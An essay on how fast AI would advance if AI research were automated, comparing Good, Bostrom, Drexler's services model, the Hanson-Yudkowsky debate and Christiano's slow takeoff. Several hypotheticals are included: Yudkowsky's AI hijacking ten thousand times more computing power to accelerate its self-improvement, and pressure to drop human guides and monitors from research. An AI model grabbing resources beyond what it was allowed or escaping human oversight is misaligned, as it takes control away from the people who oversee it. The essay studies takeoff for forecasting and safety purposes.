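# How fast AI would advance if AI research were automated piece by piece

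## What takeoff means and what AI research consists of

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. How that period goes depends a good deal on the fact that AI systems can do some of the research that produces better AI systems, so progress can feed on itself. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted in July 2025, describes developers already using new models in their own research, often before releasing them. The experts could not agree whether progress would then speed up or level off. CSET warns that new data may not settle the matter, because people with different forecasts also hold different views of how AI research works.

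### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good, is the best-known statement of the idea. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

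According to the timeline of early ideas in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good had already described the same mechanism in 1959, and Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers".

Good left implicit that the design process repeats. Ord (2026) spells this out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than its maker. Suppose the second system is 10 percent better than the first, the third is 5 percent better than the second, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. Ord counts cases like this, where the improvements level off, as recursive self-improvement along with the explosive ones. Good wrote that the explosion would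 "unquestionably" follow, but his premises show only that a loop exists. Whether it explodes depends on the size of the gains and the time each round takes.

Good's definition also requires the machine to outperform people at everything, though his argument relies only on its ability to design machines. Designing AI systems consists of many tasks, and AI could take these over one at a time while people do the rest. The feedback loop, in which AI helps build better AI, would then start slowly, long before anything ultraintelligent exists.

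### How fast

Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level. A takeoff could be fast or slow whether it starts early or late.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed three categories of takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He sorted them by duration because the time available limits how people can respond. Decades leave room for new laws and treaties, but in a few days people can use only what they prepared beforehand. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. He based this on a formula that divides the effort going into AI by the difficulty of improving it. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, Katja Grace lays out the argument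 in ten steps and adds that it does not seem to hold.

Other writers use the same adjectives for different durations, which causes a lot of confusion. In *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter on the subject, a slow takeoff takes months or years and a fast one perhaps days or hours. A two-year takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by the textbook's. Even the slow takeoff that the AI researcher Paul Christiano pictures is something like the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster.

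Definitions of takeoff also differ in where they start. Bostrom measures from the point when a machine reaches human level. In the textbook, the question is how quickly AI becomes dramatically more powerful than it is today. If AI takes over research task by task, there may be no particular day on which it reaches human level, because the same system can beat experts at one task and fail at the next. A figure for the length of a takeoff means little without its start and end points.

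### How smooth

A continuous takeoff is one without large jumps above the earlier trend. It need not be gradual, although people often take "continuous" to mean that.

Suppose a company keeps an index of how much research work its AI systems do. The index doubles in the first twelve months, and each later doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before it, so the next three take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. The curve has no jumps, and anyone who noticed the pattern after three or four doublings could draw the rest. Yet the index reaches a thousand times its starting value after about four and a half years, and a million times its starting value less than six months later.

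(Taken literally, the rule packs infinitely many doublings into sixty months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real process to do this. Such a curve can still describe a long stretch of progress well before something else takes over.)

Continuity is a measure of surprise, as the textbook treats it, only for an observer who has fitted the right curve. Someone who assumed that the index would keep doubling every twelve months would have predicted a 22-fold rise by the time it had actually risen a thousandfold. Smooth progress therefore gives little warning to people who track the level of the index rather than its acceleration.

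Progress can also look more sudden to a company's customers than to its staff. If the company in the example releases a new version every six months, its customers could see the entire last thousandfold rise in one release, while its staff would see ten successive doublings. Ord lists larger jumps per release among the dangers of a fast loop, because society then loses the chance to learn from the harmful effects of systems of intermediate power.

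Progress can also be slow and jumpy. If an index doubles once a decade, leaps eightfold in a week because of one discovery, and then goes back to doubling once a decade, it has had a discontinuity without taking off quickly.

Some recent evidence on smoothness comes from ordinary work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) contrast "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly becomes good at a small set of tasks, with "rising tides", in which it improves more continuously across many. Workers evaluated AI on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and more than 17,000 evaluations showed little sign of crashing waves. This supports continuity so far, but it is weaker evidence about a period in which AI does most of AI research, since the tasks came from the general labour market and the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

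### How many developers

Takeoffs also differ in how many developers take part and how close together they stay. The textbook calls a takeoff unipolar if one system or organisation pulls far ahead of all others, and multipolar if several advance with comparable abilities.

The faster progress becomes, the larger the gap that a fixed delay produces. If a rival follows the same invented curve, always three months behind the leader, the leader's index is 1.2 times the rival's after the first year, 3.3 times when the leader reaches a thousand, and about 180 times when the leader reaches a million. This is the mechanism behind Ord's remark that recursive improvement widens the gap between a leading system and one a few months behind, and so makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The arithmetic rests on the large assumption that the rival cannot copy, buy or steal what the leader has found.

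Even a 180-fold lead on some index does not by itself give its holder what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a level of technological and other advantages that would enable its holder to achieve "complete world domination". How large a lead that takes depends on what everyone else has. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the term, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Even when the outcome is known, it is hard to tell whether one side had such an advantage. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers disputed whether the Spanish had one over the Aztecs and Incas. A few hundred men brought down empires of millions, but epidemics and a great many local allies helped them.

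### The work and what goes into it

CSET defines AI research and development as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also counts research on safety and security.

An imaginary project shows most of what AI research involves. A researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same text if training presented it in a different order. The team first decides whether this idea is worth trying ahead of the others on its list. It then writes and debugs the code, prepares the data, and trains several small models with each order across many machines, watching for failures. Next, it analyzes the results with tests sensitive enough to detect a difference if there is one. If the change helps, the team uses it in a full-scale training run, where problems are expensive and the team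 relies on rules of thumb and improvised interventions. The results may suggest another idea, and the cycle repeats.

| Task | What it involves | Inputs it leans on most |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Coming up with ideas and ranking them | People, AI labour |
| Writing code | Building and debugging experiments and training software | People, AI labour |
| Running experiments | Testing ideas at small scale, watching for failures, analysing results | Experiment compute |
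| Training | Producing a full-scale model and keeping the run on course | Training compute, data |
| Evaluation | Building tests and measuring what a model can do | People, AI labour, some compute |
| Data | Collecting, cleaning and generating examples | People, AI labour, compute |
| Chip design | Designing the processors that all the other tasks run on | Engineers, AI labour, compute for simulation |

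This list is coarse. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, named after the task database that economists use to track automation, divides the research workflow of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are the authors' own judgements, and they present the work as a first attempt. What counts as AI research is also debatable. Chan and colleagues describe a cycle of ideas, experiments and analysis with no separate stage for chip design, though new chips plainly make AI better.

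The inputs in the last column need some explanation. "Compute" is computing power. Experiment compute goes on testing ideas, and training compute on the large runs that produce finished models. AI labour is research work that AI systems do, and it differs from human labour in an important way: a company gets more of it by running more copies. Ord, following earlier economic models, writes the amount as a product,

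AI labour = compute for running the AI × efficiency of the AI.

If better software doubles the efficiency of running AI researchers, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. But those chips cannot run experiments at the same time, so a company that moves chips from experiments to AI researchers gets more ideas but runs fewer tests of them.

Outsiders can see little of how companies make that trade. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how many researchers they employ, how they divide their compute among uses, and the capital share, meaning the part of research spending that goes to equipment and computing instead of people. A rising capital share could mean that AI is replacing researchers or that the company is buying more chips for bigger training runs, so the figure is hard to interpret on its own. They recommend using the measures in combination.

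AI has advanced unevenly across these tasks. Chan and colleagues report that the gains are clearest in coding, and they cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. They found little data on whether AI can help prevent problems during large training runs. They expect people to do less of the research and to shift towards checking that AI systems have designed and run the experiments correctly.

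None of these tasks requires a system that can do all the others. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues for a service-based path to very capable AI, in which many separate AI systems each perform particular tasks, including developing new AI systems. The improvement loop then runs through a whole company or research community, so no single machine has to redesign itself.

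## Drexler's argument that automating research tasks leads to superintelligent services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presented his argument as a series of questions and answers in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico. He argues that AI systems come from research and development, and that they will eventually be able to perform the tasks that people do. Research and development is itself "a bunch of tasks to automate", so AI will come to do the work that produces AI, a process Drexler calls recursive technology improvement. This leads to comprehensive AI services (CAIS), which can together do what a general intelligence could, because one of those services is developing new ones.

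### The argument step by step

In the full report, Drexler states the middle of this chain as a syllogism. His hypothesis is that advances in AI will let people incrementally automate and speed up every human task. The parts of AI research not yet automated are human tasks, so he concludes that advances in AI will let people incrementally automate and speed up all of AI research.

The conclusion follows easily if the hypothesis is true, so the argument depends almost entirely on that hypothesis, which Drexler labels as one. He also argues that people waiting for a machine that could rewrite itself had overlooked the automation of AI research already under way. His examples, mostly from 2017, are programs that searched for good training settings and others that discovered better network designs or better rules for adjusting a network as it learns. A person still had to define the space that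 each program searched. Drexler expected this task, along with fundamental innovations, to depend on human insight for some time, but he thought that even narrow automation could greatly speed up the testing of human ideas and so bring the next tools sooner.

Drexler calls the process "asymptotically recursive", meaning that research gets ever closer to needing no human work but need not ever reach that point. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours of human work, and each generation of tools automates half of the human work that remains. People then put in 500 hours, then 250, then 125, and after ten generations about one. Each hour of human work now produces about a thousand times as much progress, even though the project never becomes fully automatic.

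Drexler claims that this yield per unit of human effort can rise without obvious bound. The claim concerns effort, not calendar time. If the same project needs three months of training runs, it will still take at least three months in the tenth generation. The term "asymptotic" also doesn't specify when the human share will become small, since the halving could happen every year or every decade.

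### Improvement without a self

Drexler complains that later writers turned Good's ultraintelligent machine into a single agent that acts in the world and keeps transforming itself. He thinks such an agent has no natural role in AI research, whose tasks are only loosely connected. A tool that builds AI systems is a product of research, so better research produces a better tool, which helps research. This is a real feedback loop, but it doesn't involve an agent improving itself.

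For example, a better code-writing model might let one team speed up the software that runs its chips. The faster software could let another team train more test models, and one of those tests might turn up a better way to train code-writing models. This would complete a feedback loop without any program changing its own code. Each tool could be fixed software that its developers replace with a new version.

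Drexler also argues that AI research would speed up before anyone could build a self-improving agent, and this point matters more for takeoff. Any system that could redesign itself would have to be good at developing AI, and it would have weaker predecessors that were fairly good at it. Their developers would already know how to use them and would apply them to ordinary research tasks.

In *Drexler on AI Risk*, Peter McCluskey (2019), an early reviewer, sees a precedent in Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology. He writes that Drexler first described machines that copy themselves, but that fear of runaway copying led him to recommend factories whose products could improve the factories, with no single machine able to replicate. In both fields, Drexler kept the recursive improvement but removed the need for a single system that copies or improves itself. That may make the process easier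 to control, but the recursion could still make it fast.

### Why this is not a forecast of slow takeoff

Drexler writes that the CAIS model needs no assumptions about how fast people automate research tasks, or in what order. The model therefore doesn't predict a slow takeoff, even though it describes automation that happens bit by bit. He calls research automation the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. He expects the feedback loops to tighten until AI develops at a pace with "no obvious limits", and he allows that steep acceleration could open wide gaps between competing groups. He also warns that familiar risks, such as misuse and economic disruption, may arrive sooner than people expect.

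McCluskey lists a somewhat sudden intelligence explosion in the fairly near future among the claims that Drexler does not dispute, though he notes that Drexler is more cautious than most writers about predicting one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarized the report in January 2019, and an abstract of his summary also describes automated research leading to an intelligence explosion. Drexler and writers like Bostrom disagree mostly about what kind of system would undergo the explosion.

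One part of the report gives a reason to expect fast progress. Drexler estimates the capacity of a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations a second relative to a human brain. An image-recognition network of the time needed about 10¹⁰ operations a second to handle ten frames a second, which is one hundred-thousandth of the computer's capacity. The visual cortex makes up at least a tenth of the brain. If equivalent work takes up one percent of the visual cortex, it uses a thousandth of the brain, so the computer would have about a hundred times the brain's capacity. The same method gives a factor of 1,000 for speech recognition and 100 for translation.

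Drexler admits that the brain fractions are educated guesses, and matching a brain on a narrow task is weak evidence about the rest of what brains do. But if the estimate is roughly right, the hardware for superhuman performance will already exist when the software is developed. Drexler writes that the potential for swift change would then be unprecedented.

### Participation, guidance and monitoring

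Drexler distinguishes three roles for the people who remain in AI research. Participants carry out steps of the research themselves, so the work may have to wait for them. Guides set objectives and assess results. Monitors watch for signs of danger, such as odd flows of information or unexpected abilities in a new component, so that someone can step in. In his view, only participants can delay the research loop, because guidance and monitoring happen outside it. A developer could then remove the participants to speed up research while keeping the guides and monitors for safety.

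Drexler restricts the claim to basic research on algorithms, training methods and research tools. The results of this research need not affect the outside world directly. Developing applications, by contrast, takes a lot of human involvement because the aim is to give people something they want.

The claim that guidance adds no delay is too strong, even for basic research. Suppose an automated system designs, runs and analyses an experiment every two days, and a panel of researchers needs two weeks to judge whether a result is good. If the system waits for the verdict, guidance becomes participation, and each round takes sixteen days. If it carries on, seven more rounds may go in a direction the panel rejects. Two weeks of judging would hardly matter if each round took six months, but it matters more as research speeds up.

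Drexler's partial answer is that people need not judge every result, because their feedback can train the automated parts of the research system and guide how it allocates resources. This should work well when a score captures what the researchers want, such as the same accuracy with less computing power. It is less convincing when someone has to decide whether a strange result is worth a year's work, or whether a benchmark still measures anything. One of his examples of guidance is to see how well new components perform in application development, but he places that work outside the loop, and it runs at a human pace.

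Monitoring has a milder form of the same difficulty. It doesn't slow the research loop until the monitors find a problem. Then they must either stop the research or let later rounds build on the problem while they investigate.

McCluskey is also unsure whether human oversight is compatible with rapid development. He imagines someone asking AI to cure cancer. On Drexler's approach, people would break the request into narrower goals, with a lot of help from AI, and check that each was acceptable. This might take hours or months longer than letting an agent simply go ahead. McCluskey expects most people to accept the delay, but he is unsettled by how close the case comes to a real temptation to use the agent instead. A cancer cure is an application, so the example doesn't undermine the claim about basic research, but it does suggest that waiting for people may cause the longest delays when research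 is being turned into something the world can use.

Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler several times, expects strong pressure to remove people even from the guiding role. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019), he gives the example of a chief executive who cannot improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on another's execution of it. The company would then have no reason to keep the executive.

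Drexler thinks that senior people will keep making strategic decisions, because quality matters more than speed there and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. His example is American nuclear strategy, which officials revise over years even though it provides for very quick responses. That seems right for nuclear strategy, but it is harder to believe of a company whose research system finishes an experiment every two days, with a competitor close behind. Choosing the next line of research is a strategic decision, but the company would have to make it at the speed that Drexler associates with missile defence. A manager who slowed that choice down would be acting as a guide in Drexler's terms, but would also give the competitor an opportunity to get ahead.

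### Which premises support a smooth takeoff

The hypothesis that AI can automate every human task supports only the conclusion that AI will eventually automate them all. It would still hold if little happened for fifty years and AI then automated all the remaining tasks in one week. Some evidence suggests that automation has begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work. Anthropic adds that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that this outcome is not inevitable.

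Toner and colleagues report that some observers take such evidence as a sign that fully automated research is on the way, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. On Drexler's account both could be right, since full automation would come about by extending tools in this way. The two groups disagree about whether these extensions will eventually automate every research task.

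Drexler argues that if developers can automate any given set of human tasks, they can automate any part of AI research and, in the limit, all of it. This works for a fixed list of tasks, but the inference is less secure if automation creates new ones. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, a later essay by Drexler, describes tools that automate routine tasks while making new ones tractable. If new tasks keep appearing, machines could eventually take over every task on today's list and people could still be busy. Drexler could answer that the new tasks are human tasks too, so AI will eventually do them, or do them from the start. That is a good answer once AI learns new work faster than people do, but until then new tasks can keep the human share of the work from shrinking.

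Most of the case for a smooth takeoff depends on research being automated "a bit at a time", and Ngo raises a serious objection to this. He argues that many complex tasks do not split into separable parts. To write his review, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, update it as he went, and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how a set of services would divide up that work. If choosing a research direction is similar, partial automation may not help much, and people would keep doing it until a single system could do all of it.

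Ngo also points out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If the same is true of machines, one advance could automate many tasks at once.

Language models fit this second point fairly well. Reviewing his report in 2023, Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, a single general technology turned out to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He added that developers still adapt such models to particular jobs, so the services remain distinct even when the underlying model does not. For takeoff, though, the shared model matters more, because one new release can affect many research tasks at once. Overall progress may still be smooth if the models themselves improve gradually, but having many tasks to automate does not guarantee it.

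Like Good's argument, Drexler's does not show that each step of automation would speed up the next, because it contains no numbers for the difficulty of the tasks or the strength of the tools. Suppose each new task takes twice as much work to automate as the one before. If each success makes the developers 1.5 times as productive, each step takes a third longer than the last, so the process slows down even though the tools help every time. If each success makes them 2.5 times as productive, each step takes only 80 percent as long as the last, and the process accelerates.

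In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler writes that relaxing a single bottleneck yields only incremental change, while breaking all of them would mean a revolution. Steady automation could therefore speed up overall research only slightly for a long while and then greatly towards the end, without any sudden change in the tools.

The best support for continuity comes from the report's discussion of safety, where Drexler argues that similar but simpler systems will precede advanced ones, and that large successes and failures rarely come before small ones. Low-power nuclear chain reactions preceded nuclear explosions, and small aircraft crashed before large ones did. AI systems classified handwritten digits, then photographs, and later steered cars. So before a kind of AI shows enormously surprising abilities, it will probably show lesser but still impressive ones.

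This is a reasonable induction, but it concerns the order of events, not the time between them. The first atomic explosion came less than three years after the first controlled chain reaction. The physicists who had worked on both were prepared for it, but hardly anyone else was. Drexler concludes only that people with that earlier experience would not find an enormous leap enormously surprising. He also writes that there need be no technological discontinuities on the way to thorough automation, which is weaker than predicting none.

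Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the last step of the argument, from automated AI research to superintelligent services of every kind, arguing that automating research and development is not sufficient for superintelligence. Drexler's own description of application development gives some grounds for caution, since it includes finding out what users want, testing the system, putting it to use, collecting feedback and upgrading it. Better algorithms would shorten much of this, but a service that treats patients would still have to be shown to work on patients. Basic AI research could therefore take off well before most of the services do.

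### What Drexler has added since

In the 2023 review, Drexler judged that his abstract model of AI development fitted the facts quite well, though the technology had diverged far from what he had anticipated. His main example of AI improving AI was now language models producing training data for other language models. He had said that oversight need not cause delays under fast, nearly complete automation of basic research, but such automation had not yet occurred.

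Drexler also conceded that language models suggested general agents might be more directly accessible than he had thought, and he now considered it likely that someone would develop them. This bears on Ngo's 2019 forecast. Ngo found it plausible that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he expected unified agents, once they existed, to overtake the services, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and optimise harder for self-improvement. He therefore thought CAIS might describe the early steps well but the most dangerous period badly. If Ngo is right, a period of smooth progress through automation could be followed by much faster progress. Drexler's timing argument suggests that the change would be somewhat less sharp, since the agents would have to overtake a research system that was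 already advancing quickly.

In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler forecasts the automation of every task, which he had treated as a hypothesis in the 2019 report. He writes that the comprehensive automation of research has become a question of "timelines, not outcomes". He also expects capabilities to accumulate gradually and compound, without sudden leaps across the whole system.

Drexler's evidence is the history of research tools. Researchers once worked out by hand, for each family of models, the formulas for adjusting a neural network during training. Software such as Theano automated this and, together with large datasets and faster chips, set off the growth of deep learning. Better methods of choosing training settings have often made the search at least ten times more efficient than naive methods do. These are good examples of tools whose gains compound, but they come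 from a period when people carried the gains from one tool to the next. Drexler calls the feedback "human-mediated", and progress may have been gradual partly for that reason.

In a follow-up essay, *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, Drexler considers projects that combine many AI components into one complex system. He expects automation to cut these projects from years of human effort to months or weeks. He says some teams already test hundreds of design variants at once. Going from two years to two weeks would be a speedup of about fifty times. Drexler does not say when he expects this to happen.

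## How intelligence-explosion and slow-takeoff models differ from the services model

Drexler describes a way of organising automated research and leaves its speed open. Most other models of takeoff include a claim about speed, and they differ mainly because they are based on different views of what drives progress. The models also imply different early signs, so people may be able to tell which one fits before a takeoff is over.

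### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's model is a single equation, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, whether from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose 100 researchers raise a system's test score by 10 points a year, and the system then learns to do as much research as another 100 people. Its score should now rise by 20 points a year if further points are no harder to gain, but by only 10 if they have become twice as hard.

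Bostrom's equation is close to true by definition, since he offers no unit of intelligence and so no measurement could contradict it. It still helps sort arguments for a fast takeoff into reasons to think improvement will become easy and reasons to think the effort put into it will grow enormously.

Bostrom expects easy gains partly because a human-level system that reads very quickly would learn a great deal once it had access to the internet. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, a participant asked why such a system would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level. Developers did train language models on a large part of the web while the models were still far worse than people at most work, so little of that gain is left for a later jump.

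The case for speed then has to rest on growing effort, with the system eventually doing most of the work of improving itself. Another participant found this part weak, because effort on particular projects grows all the time, and it is a big further step to a project whose useful output rivals the rest of the world's. Fast progress in Drexler's model doesn't require that step, because a whole research community already takes part in its improvement loop. A single developer would still need something like that step to pull far ahead.

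### Yudkowsky's sudden local takeoff

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that one project could take that step, and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the blog posts in which they fought this out in late 2008. ("Foom" is their word for extremely rapid self-improvement.)

Yudkowsky distinguishes the process that makes improvements from the things it improves. Evolution produced cats and dinosaurs, but its products rarely changed how evolution works, though sex did. Scientists build on earlier discoveries, but with much the same brains as the first farmers. On this view, all progress so far has come from optimisers of nearly constant power, whereas an AI that could redesign itself would increase its own optimising power. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compares this change to reinvesting the interest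 on a bond.

Yudkowsky then argues that such a loop should either fizzle out or explode, since a gentle takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One reader objected that compound interest can run at any rate, so there is no dividing line between fast and slow takeoffs. Another asked how Yudkowsky could call a gentle takeoff unlikely while holding that no mathematics can predict a takeoff's course. Yudkowsky answered that the speeds people would call gradual are a tiny part of the possible range, much as livable temperatures are rare in the universe. This would be convincing if the loop's speed were a random draw, but a reader replied that people might be improving AI for years beforehand, and that the AI would still rely on the human economy for parts. The loop would therefore start at a human pace, and Yudkowsky needs to explain why that pace would change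 abruptly.

He offers several, including a sudden gain in hardware. For example, a slowly improving AI might be running on a thousand processors, with fifty years' worth of planned changes to itself still to make. If it then rents or hijacks ten thousand times as much computing power, and this makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years still shrink to five, and every later improvement also runs on the new hardware. The example works because the AI starts with so little computing power, unlike today's leading developers. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade.

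Yudkowsky also expects a jump when an AI understands AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook, because the AI could then improve the whole process that produced it. If most of the gain comes after that point, outsiders may see little of it beforehand.

Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unprecedented. His argument depends more on one project outpacing all others than on how long the takeoff lasts.

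AI has since become very useful without any such runaway. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that constructed a proof about a famous problem in fluid dynamics, and a run that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The jump could still happen, but it would now begin in a world with a lot of capable AI and several developers near the front, which makes it harder for one obscure project to overtake everyone.

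### Hanson's many small innovations

Hanson's reply begins with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its tools help improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's real-world example is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this large head start, the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools take "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

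Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, since a better mouse doesn't improve its designer's brain. This weakens Engelbart as a precedent for automated research, where the tools do some of the thinking, but it doesn't show that the loop has to stay inside one project. As a reader of Yudkowsky's post remarked, an AI that can write a better AI can do so whether or not it counts the new code as part of itself. The AI that writes the code and the AI that benefits could belong to different companies. Progress could then accelerate for Yudkowsky's reasons while coming from as many contributors as Hanson expects, which is roughly what Drexler describes.

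Yudkowsky also discussed a milder case, in which a series of drugs each added five points to people's IQ. He found it plausible that the economy would then double about every seven years, because the basic structure of progress would not have changed much. Piecemeal automation may resemble the drugs at first, making researchers somewhat more productive, and become more like the self-redesigning AI as the human share of the work gets small.

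Hanson objected more generally to the mathematics of explosions, because anyone can derive infinite growth by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else. In real economies, dozens of factors interact, some of which slow growth, and the result is usually steady exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate.

The record of AI research so far supports Hanson's view of where improvements come from. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency, measured by how little computing a given result requires, has risen about threefold a year over the past decade, and perhaps sixfold a year for modern models. They attribute this largely to many incremental changes, and less to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But human researchers did most of this work, so the pattern could change once AI does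 the research.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what minds consist of. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture, which a few deep insights could supply, while Hanson asked how much of it was accumulated content. Their test case was Cyc, an attempt to build an AI from a vast database of hand-entered facts. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of their predictions, lists Yudkowsky's doubts about Cyc among the predictions that are easier to judge. Entering facts by hand did turn out to be a poor way to build an AI. But language models had to learn an enormous amount of content from text, so neither position was entirely right.

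Hanson still expects rapid change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that, if past trends continue, the world economy will go through a transition lasting roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries. Afterwards it may double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years now. In his post *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson predicts that change will be rapid once AI can replace most workers, but spread across the world. He argues that one team could jump far ahead only if progress were unusually "lumpy", arriving in a few large packages.

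Hanson therefore expects concrete signs of problems to appear before it is too late to act on them, as he says in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He also says there that human-level AI is probably at least a century away, which now looks far too long. His point about lumps doesn't depend on that date, but the warning signs may leave much less time to act than he assumed.

### Lumpy tasks

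In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) applied the idea of lumps to Drexler's report and noticed that their arguments differed. Hanson had argued that innovations come in small pieces, while Drexler argued that tasks do, so that many narrow services could together do the work of one general agent.

Critics of Drexler expected single AI systems to handle large groups of tasks. Hanson quotes Rohin Shah, who agreed that services would come first but thought that a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. Shah pointed to computer vision and language, where systems that learned a whole task from end to end had outperformed systems assembled from parts.

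Hanson compares the expectation of one huge, unstructured AI system to an old mistake about companies. Most economies still have many firms, although Marx and Engels expected each industry to end up with one monopolist. A firm tends to do work itself when the work needs tight coordination with its main decisions, or when a contract with a supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise, buying from a smaller specialist is usually more efficient. Hanson expects AI services to follow similar rules and thinks that people who foresee one huge system are ignoring the history of both business and software.

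Tasks have proved lumpier than Drexler expected, as general language models showed, but innovations have stayed fairly small, if the efficiency record is a guide. A single model can therefore serve many tasks and still improve through thousands of modest changes. Hanson's comparison with firms may fit the products that companies build on top of such models better than the models themselves.

### Christiano's "slow" takeoff

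*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines slow takeoff in a way that can be checked. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year. Hanson puts today's doubling time at fifteen years, which means growth of less than 5 percent a year. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test can still be much faster than today's growth. For example, if world output doubled in eight years, then in four, two and one, it would pass his test and rise sixteenfold in fifteen years, the time it now takes to double once.

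Christiano's reasoning resembles Drexler's point that lesser versions of a technology come first. He argues that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it earlier, and it will have almost as large an effect. He grants that nuclear weapons are a major exception. He thinks the best counterargument is that modest changes to the brain led to a huge difference between what chimpanzees and humans can do. But developers select AI systems for usefulness, while evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so he expects intermediate AI systems to be much more useful than chimpanzees.

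In the slow-takeoff model, there are obvious signs before general AI arrives. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, an account of a 2021 debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky, describes the gradualist expectation that several years of wild economic growth will come first, and that the world will already look "pretty crazy" by the time general AI arrives.

World output is an awkward measure of AI progress, however, because it also depends on adoption. Suppose AI research speeds up smoothly for ten years while laws and cautious managers keep the results out of most of the economy. If output then doubles within one year without first having doubled over a four-year period, the takeoff counts as fast by Christiano's definition, even though the research never sped up suddenly. This is a real possibility given Drexler's distinction between basic research and applications,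 since research could run well ahead of its use.

A forecast based on jobs also shows how fast a "slow" takeoff could be. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports Tom Davidson's estimate that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Progress could be continuous throughout and still take only about four years.

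### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Two accounts from 2025 differ over where progress takes place. *Lab vs. Life* compares AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, with "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In AI 2027, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation in a research lab. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on repeated exchanges between research and real-world use, in which someone invents a method, companies turn it into products, and people and firms gradually adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will take decades, as it did with electricity, and that AI is unlikely to become powerful enough to escape human control.

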